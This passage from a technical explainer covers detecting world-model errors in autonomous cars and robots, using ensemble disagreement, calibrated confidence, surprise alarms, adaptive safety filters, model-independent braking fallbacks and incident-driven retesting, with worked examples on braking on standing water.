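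|---|---|---|
| Screen cases for other tests | Engineers rerun the failures it finds and a random sample of its passes; no approval rests on the passes | Choose 200 of 100,000 generated floods for the track |
| Supplement a physics simulator | Each does the part that it has been shown to do well, and some real runs test the two together | Generated images of water, with braking calculated from measured grip |
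| Supplement real tests | Matched pairs include real failures in every important condition, and the reported uncertainty includes the correction | Estimate the collision rate at depths already tested on the track |
| Replace a physics simulator | It matches real measurements at least as well for the same quantity, and the decision needs no extrapolation beyond them | Camera images of rain, if the car's software detects the same objects in real and generated rain |
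| Replace a repeat of real tests after an update | The earlier tests covered the same conditions, the update does not lead the car into new ones, and the result is far from the limit | New software that brakes earlier for shallow water |
| Replace all real tests of a hazard | None at present, if people could die and nobody has measured the hazard | Driving through deep floodwater |

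## Noticing model errors during operation

Testing will miss some rare failures, so they will probably first appear once a large fleet is operating. A car that plans with a world model has some chance of noticing that the model is wrong, because it can compare the model's predictions with the sensor data that arrives a moment later.

### Disagreement among separately trained models

Engineers can train several models on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and compare their predictions before the machine acts. Such a group is an ensemble. Where data are plentiful, the models usually converge on the same answer. Where data are missing, they extrapolate, often in different directions. If model $k$ of $K$ predicts a probability distribution $p_k$, one measure of their disagreement is

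$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The second term removes variation due to chance. If every model gives a box a 1% chance of catching on a shelf, $u$ is zero. If some say 0% and others 5%, it is positive.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter, which checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it if the world model predicts that the robot could no longer avoid a failure afterwards. Their filter also replaces an action when the ensemble disagrees too much about its result. They tested it in simulation on a robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 random starts.

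| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Predicted failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Predicted failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, without removing variation due to chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Checking for disagreement cut failures from 30% to 20%, but the filter replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. The filter also reduced failures when a real robot arm playing Jenga replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower.

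Ensemble disagreement works best when the danger looks unfamiliar. In another simulation by Seo and colleagues, the filter detected 95% of the unsafe states even though the car had never entered the forbidden area in its 1,000 training runs. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tried a harder case, in which a simulated car entered a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the region than outside, and stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Standing water may be just as hard to detect if it looks like an ordinary wet road.

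Models trained on the same dry-road data do not make independent errors. If they did, five models that each got standing water wrong in 10% of cases would all be wrong together in only 1 case in 100,000. Suppose the five predict decelerations of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 m/s² on standing water, where the real figure is 3. The predictions agree closely, with a standard deviation of only 0.14 m/s², but their average is 2 m/s² too high. Wang and colleagues call this kind of shared fault a common-mode failure.

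Disagreement among predictors can also fade while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used type of world model, with an ensemble of five predictors, on four simulated movement tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from states on which the predictors disagreed strongly. The disagreement soon fell to its normal level, but the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rollouts are drawn towards familiar states, where the predictors agree. The model also overestimated the rewards, so a planner might prefer such rollouts. Checking the largest disagreement anywhere in a rollout would catch some of these cases, but it would miss rollouts that started from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low throughout and the error still grew.

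*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, by Kwon, Delavari and Nam, describes a driving model in CARLA that gradually lost track of obstacles in its own predictions. Given one internal state with an obstacle and one without, a classifier could tell which was which 85% of the time when the states came from camera images, but only 71% after 15 predicted steps. Ensemble disagreement distinguished them 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The car avoided obstacles only when the researchers supplied the obstacles' coordinates. These results come from a single training run, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the failure closely matches Wang and colleagues' hypothetical example of a robot that forgets an obstacle it can no longer see.

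### Calibrated confidence in generated video

Ensembles of video models need a lot of computing, because each model may have billions of parameters. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead trained a smaller network alongside one video model. For each small patch of the predicted video, it estimates the probability $q$ that the patch is correct to within a chosen error. In one version, the training penalty is the Brier score. If a patch is correct with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

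$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Training therefore pushes the estimates towards calibration, meaning that about 80% of the patches with 80% confidence are correct.

The confidence estimates were well calibrated on held-out robot recordings, but they correlated only weakly with the size of the error (−0.37 for a version with one fixed error limit and −0.17 for a version that accepts any limit). Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs of a real robot arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or grippers. In the examples they show, low confidence marks the parts of the video that went wrong. The arm only supplied recordings for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether the estimates would have prevented an accident.

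Calibration is measured as an average, so a well-calibrated model can still be overconfident in rare conditions. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to each of 10,000 predicted stops and is wrong about 100 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, even if those 100 include every stop on standing water. Mei and colleagues also acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes the same limit for methods of this kind in general.

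### Surprise comes after the prediction has failed

Surprise is the gap between what the model predicted and what the sensors then show. Shared training data can't hide it, because the comparison is with reality. If the prediction and the state inferred from the sensors are both normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, a common measure of surprise is

$$\frac{(\mu_{\text{sensors}} - \mu_{\text{predicted}})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

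The drawback is that the warning can come too late. During a half-second delay, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres. Under the approval for wet roads, the predicted margin was 8.3 metres, so a car that waited for this warning before braking would hit the vehicle in front, even if its brakes then worked as predicted.

A lower alarm threshold gives an earlier warning but causes more needless stops. Suppose a car compares its predicted and measured speeds ten times a second, and the difference normally varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The car brakes on a wet road. The model predicts that the car will slow by 5 m/s every second, but it slows by only 3, so the difference grows by 2 m/s every second.

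| Alarm threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms in normal driving | Delay before the alarm (s) | Distance covered at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 an hour | 0.3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.1 an hour | 0.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 97 hours | 0.5 | 10 |

The table assumes independent, normally distributed differences. Real differences usually include more large values, which would cause more false alarms. Even with the table's highest threshold, a car travelling at 72 km/h would have a false alarm about every 7,000 km. If the model made a dangerous error once every 100,000 km, about 14 alarms in 15 would be false. A needless stop on a fast road can itself cause a crash.

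Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use surprise to find faulty sensors. When a machine has several sensors, their method selects the combination with the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. They tested it on driving tasks in CARLA and on simulated navigation among hazards, corrupting the sensor data with glare, delays and other faults. They compared it with an unmodified agent, one trained on noisy data, and one trained with sensors randomly switched off. The new method generally scored best, but it only matched the agent trained on noisy data when the noise was of the kind that agent had trained on. Up to five sensors failed in CARLA, but at least one always worked.

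With a single camera, the method rejects an image if the model reconstructs it unusually poorly, then relies on the model's prediction until the images improve. In the driving tests, the threshold for rejection was five standard deviations. A similar procedure raised the average quality score of Cosmos, Nvidia's video model, from 0.755 to 0.810 when the input video was corrupted. That score covers qualities such as consistency and smoothness, so it doesn't show that the predicted motion was right. Zollicoffer and colleagues report no tests on real vehicles or robots.

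In rare cases, this method could make matters worse because it assumes that the sensors are wrong and the model is right. If a car skids on standing water, the method may ignore the sensors that show the skid. The single-camera version may reject an image of a flooded road because the model's training data included no such images. A mismatch between the model's prediction and a sensor reading isn't enough to show which is wrong. If radar, wheel sensors and a camera all show the car slowing less than predicted, the model is more likely to be wrong. The car should drive more cautiously until the cause is clear.

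### Correcting the safety of the next action

Cao and Bansal's method uses recent surprise to make the next safety estimate more pessimistic. Their filter repeats these steps while the robot works:

1. Infer the current internal state $z_t$ from the sensors and measure its distance from the predicted state $\hat z_t$, which is the error $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$.
2. Use the errors so far to choose a radius that should cover most new ones.
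3. Predict the next state for the action that the robot is about to take.
4. Search all the states within the radius of that prediction for the one with the lowest estimated safety.
5. If that estimate is too low, replace the action with one from a safety policy.

The radius adapts through $\alpha$, the share of errors allowed to fall outside it. With the researchers' settings, an error outside the radius lowers $\alpha$ by 0.04, which widens the next radius, and an error inside raises $\alpha$ by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside. A cap keeps the search from reaching states that make no physical sense.

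For the car on the wet road, recent errors might show that it decelerates 1 m/s² less than predicted. Lowering the predicted deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s² changes the margin from 8.3 to −8.3 metres, so the car would drop back.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 500 recordings, 150 of them failures. They then replayed 20 failed and 20 successful action sequences with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. The three baselines were a filter that never adapts, the ensemble filter of Seo and colleagues, and ACoFi, which adapts when its own safety estimates are inconsistent over time.

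In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the runs that would have failed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, only the new filter and the ensemble filter still rescued many. When the model received its observations ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the best baseline rescued 50% fewer runs than the new filter.

These results on real hardware are encouraging, but a replayed action sequence doesn't react when the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal also ran a closed-loop simulation in which an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the timing or delayed the observations, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures but often stalled the arm. The new filter had the highest success rate.

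The method's mathematical guarantee is again about an average. With the hardware settings, a run of $T$ steps has at least a 75% chance that the share of errors outside the radius is no more than

$$0.2 + 0.25 + \frac{17}{T}$$

For a run of 100 steps, which takes just under seven seconds, that limit is 62%. The guarantee also assumes that the run resembles those used to set the cap. A single error can make a tomato miss the bin. Cao and Bansal say that their method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

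The correction also can't begin until an error appears. Gentle braking reveals little about standing water, because tyres often have enough grip for it even in the wet. The first large error may therefore come during the emergency stop, when the car is already braking as hard as it can.

### A fallback that does not depend on the model

An alarm helps only if the machine can then do something safe. The filters of Seo and colleagues and of Cao and Bansal take their replacement actions from a policy trained inside the same world model. If that model is wrong about standing water, the fallback may be wrong about it too. Such a fallback often worked in the experiments, but a safety case should not rely on it.

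A car could instead fall back on measured distances, a simple equation and a pessimistic figure for grip. Suppose track tests show that the car can brake at 2 m/s² or more in the worst conditions it is allowed to drive in. With a one-second delay and a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s², a gap of 45 metres is enough if

$$45 + \frac{v^2}{12} - v - \frac{v^2}{4} \ge 0$$

which means a speed of at most 13.7 m/s, or 49 km/h. After an alarm, the car would slow to that speed without consulting the world model. The distance should come straight from a sensor such as radar, because the model's internal state may have lost the vehicle ahead.

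Slowing gently from 20 to 13.7 m/s, at 1 m/s², takes more than six seconds, so this fallback protects only against emergencies that have not yet begun. Stopping is sometimes worse, for example in a motorway lane or in rising water, so engineers have to choose a fallback for each place where the car may drive. They should also test each fallback with the world model disconnected, which quickly reveals any hidden dependence on the model.

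Engineers can estimate how much the alarm and the fallback achieve together. If the model makes a dangerous error in 1 stop in 10,000, the alarm catches 80% of these in time and the fallback then works 90% of the time, the remaining risk is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 28 \text{ in a million}$$

That is a worthwhile reduction of 72%. But the 80% figure has to be estimated from dangerous errors that someone has staged or recorded, and the alarm may do worse on kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

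### From incident reports to new tests

A prediction error detected too late to protect one car can still help developers protect others. They can compare logged predictions with what the sensors later showed, including on drives without an alarm, because a log of alarms alone leaves out every error the alarm missed. *MEND* has this gap because it keeps only the predictions its detector flags and uses them to retrain the model. Hansen and Wang use their warning signals to choose what data to collect next. Their system tries several action sequences in the model and picks the one with the highest warning score to carry out in the real environment, which in their case was a simulator. On a public road, this would mean seeking out the situations the model handles worst, so a carmaker should do it only on a closed track.

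An incident report should include the sensor data from before and after the event, the model's predictions, the software version, whether an alarm went off, and what the fallback did. Near misses should be reported too, because they are more common. Engineers can then start the model from the recorded state, give it the recorded actions and see whether it predicts the incident. If it doesn't, they should vary the speed, water depth and tyre wear to find out how far the error extends, and confirm the results on a track. They should keep some of the new cases out of the training data for later tests.

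Other developers could use the same reports. Lai and colleagues built their tests of dangerous actions partly from accident reports and partly from safety manuals. If more reports were published, developers could base more of their tests on accidents that happened rather than on hazards listed in safety manuals.

The manufacturer and the approval authority should agree before release which findings would end the approval. Suppose the approval assumed that the simulator overestimates braking by more than the permitted amount in at most 1 wet stop in 10,000. If so, the chance of at least one such error in the fleet's first 1,000 wet stops is at most about 10%, and the chance of two or more is at most about 0.5%. One error could be bad luck but calls for an investigation, and a second is a strong reason to suspend the approval until the investigation ends. Errors by two cars at the same puddle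 count as one event in this calculation, but the fleet should still avoid that puddle after the first error.

The authority can withdraw only part of an approval. If the errors occur only in water more than 1 mm deep and the car can reliably detect such water, the authority can remove it from the approved conditions, much as Waymo tightened its own weather restrictions after the flood in San Antonio. If the car can't detect the depth, it can't follow the restriction, and the authority should withdraw the approval for all wet roads until new tests support restoring it.
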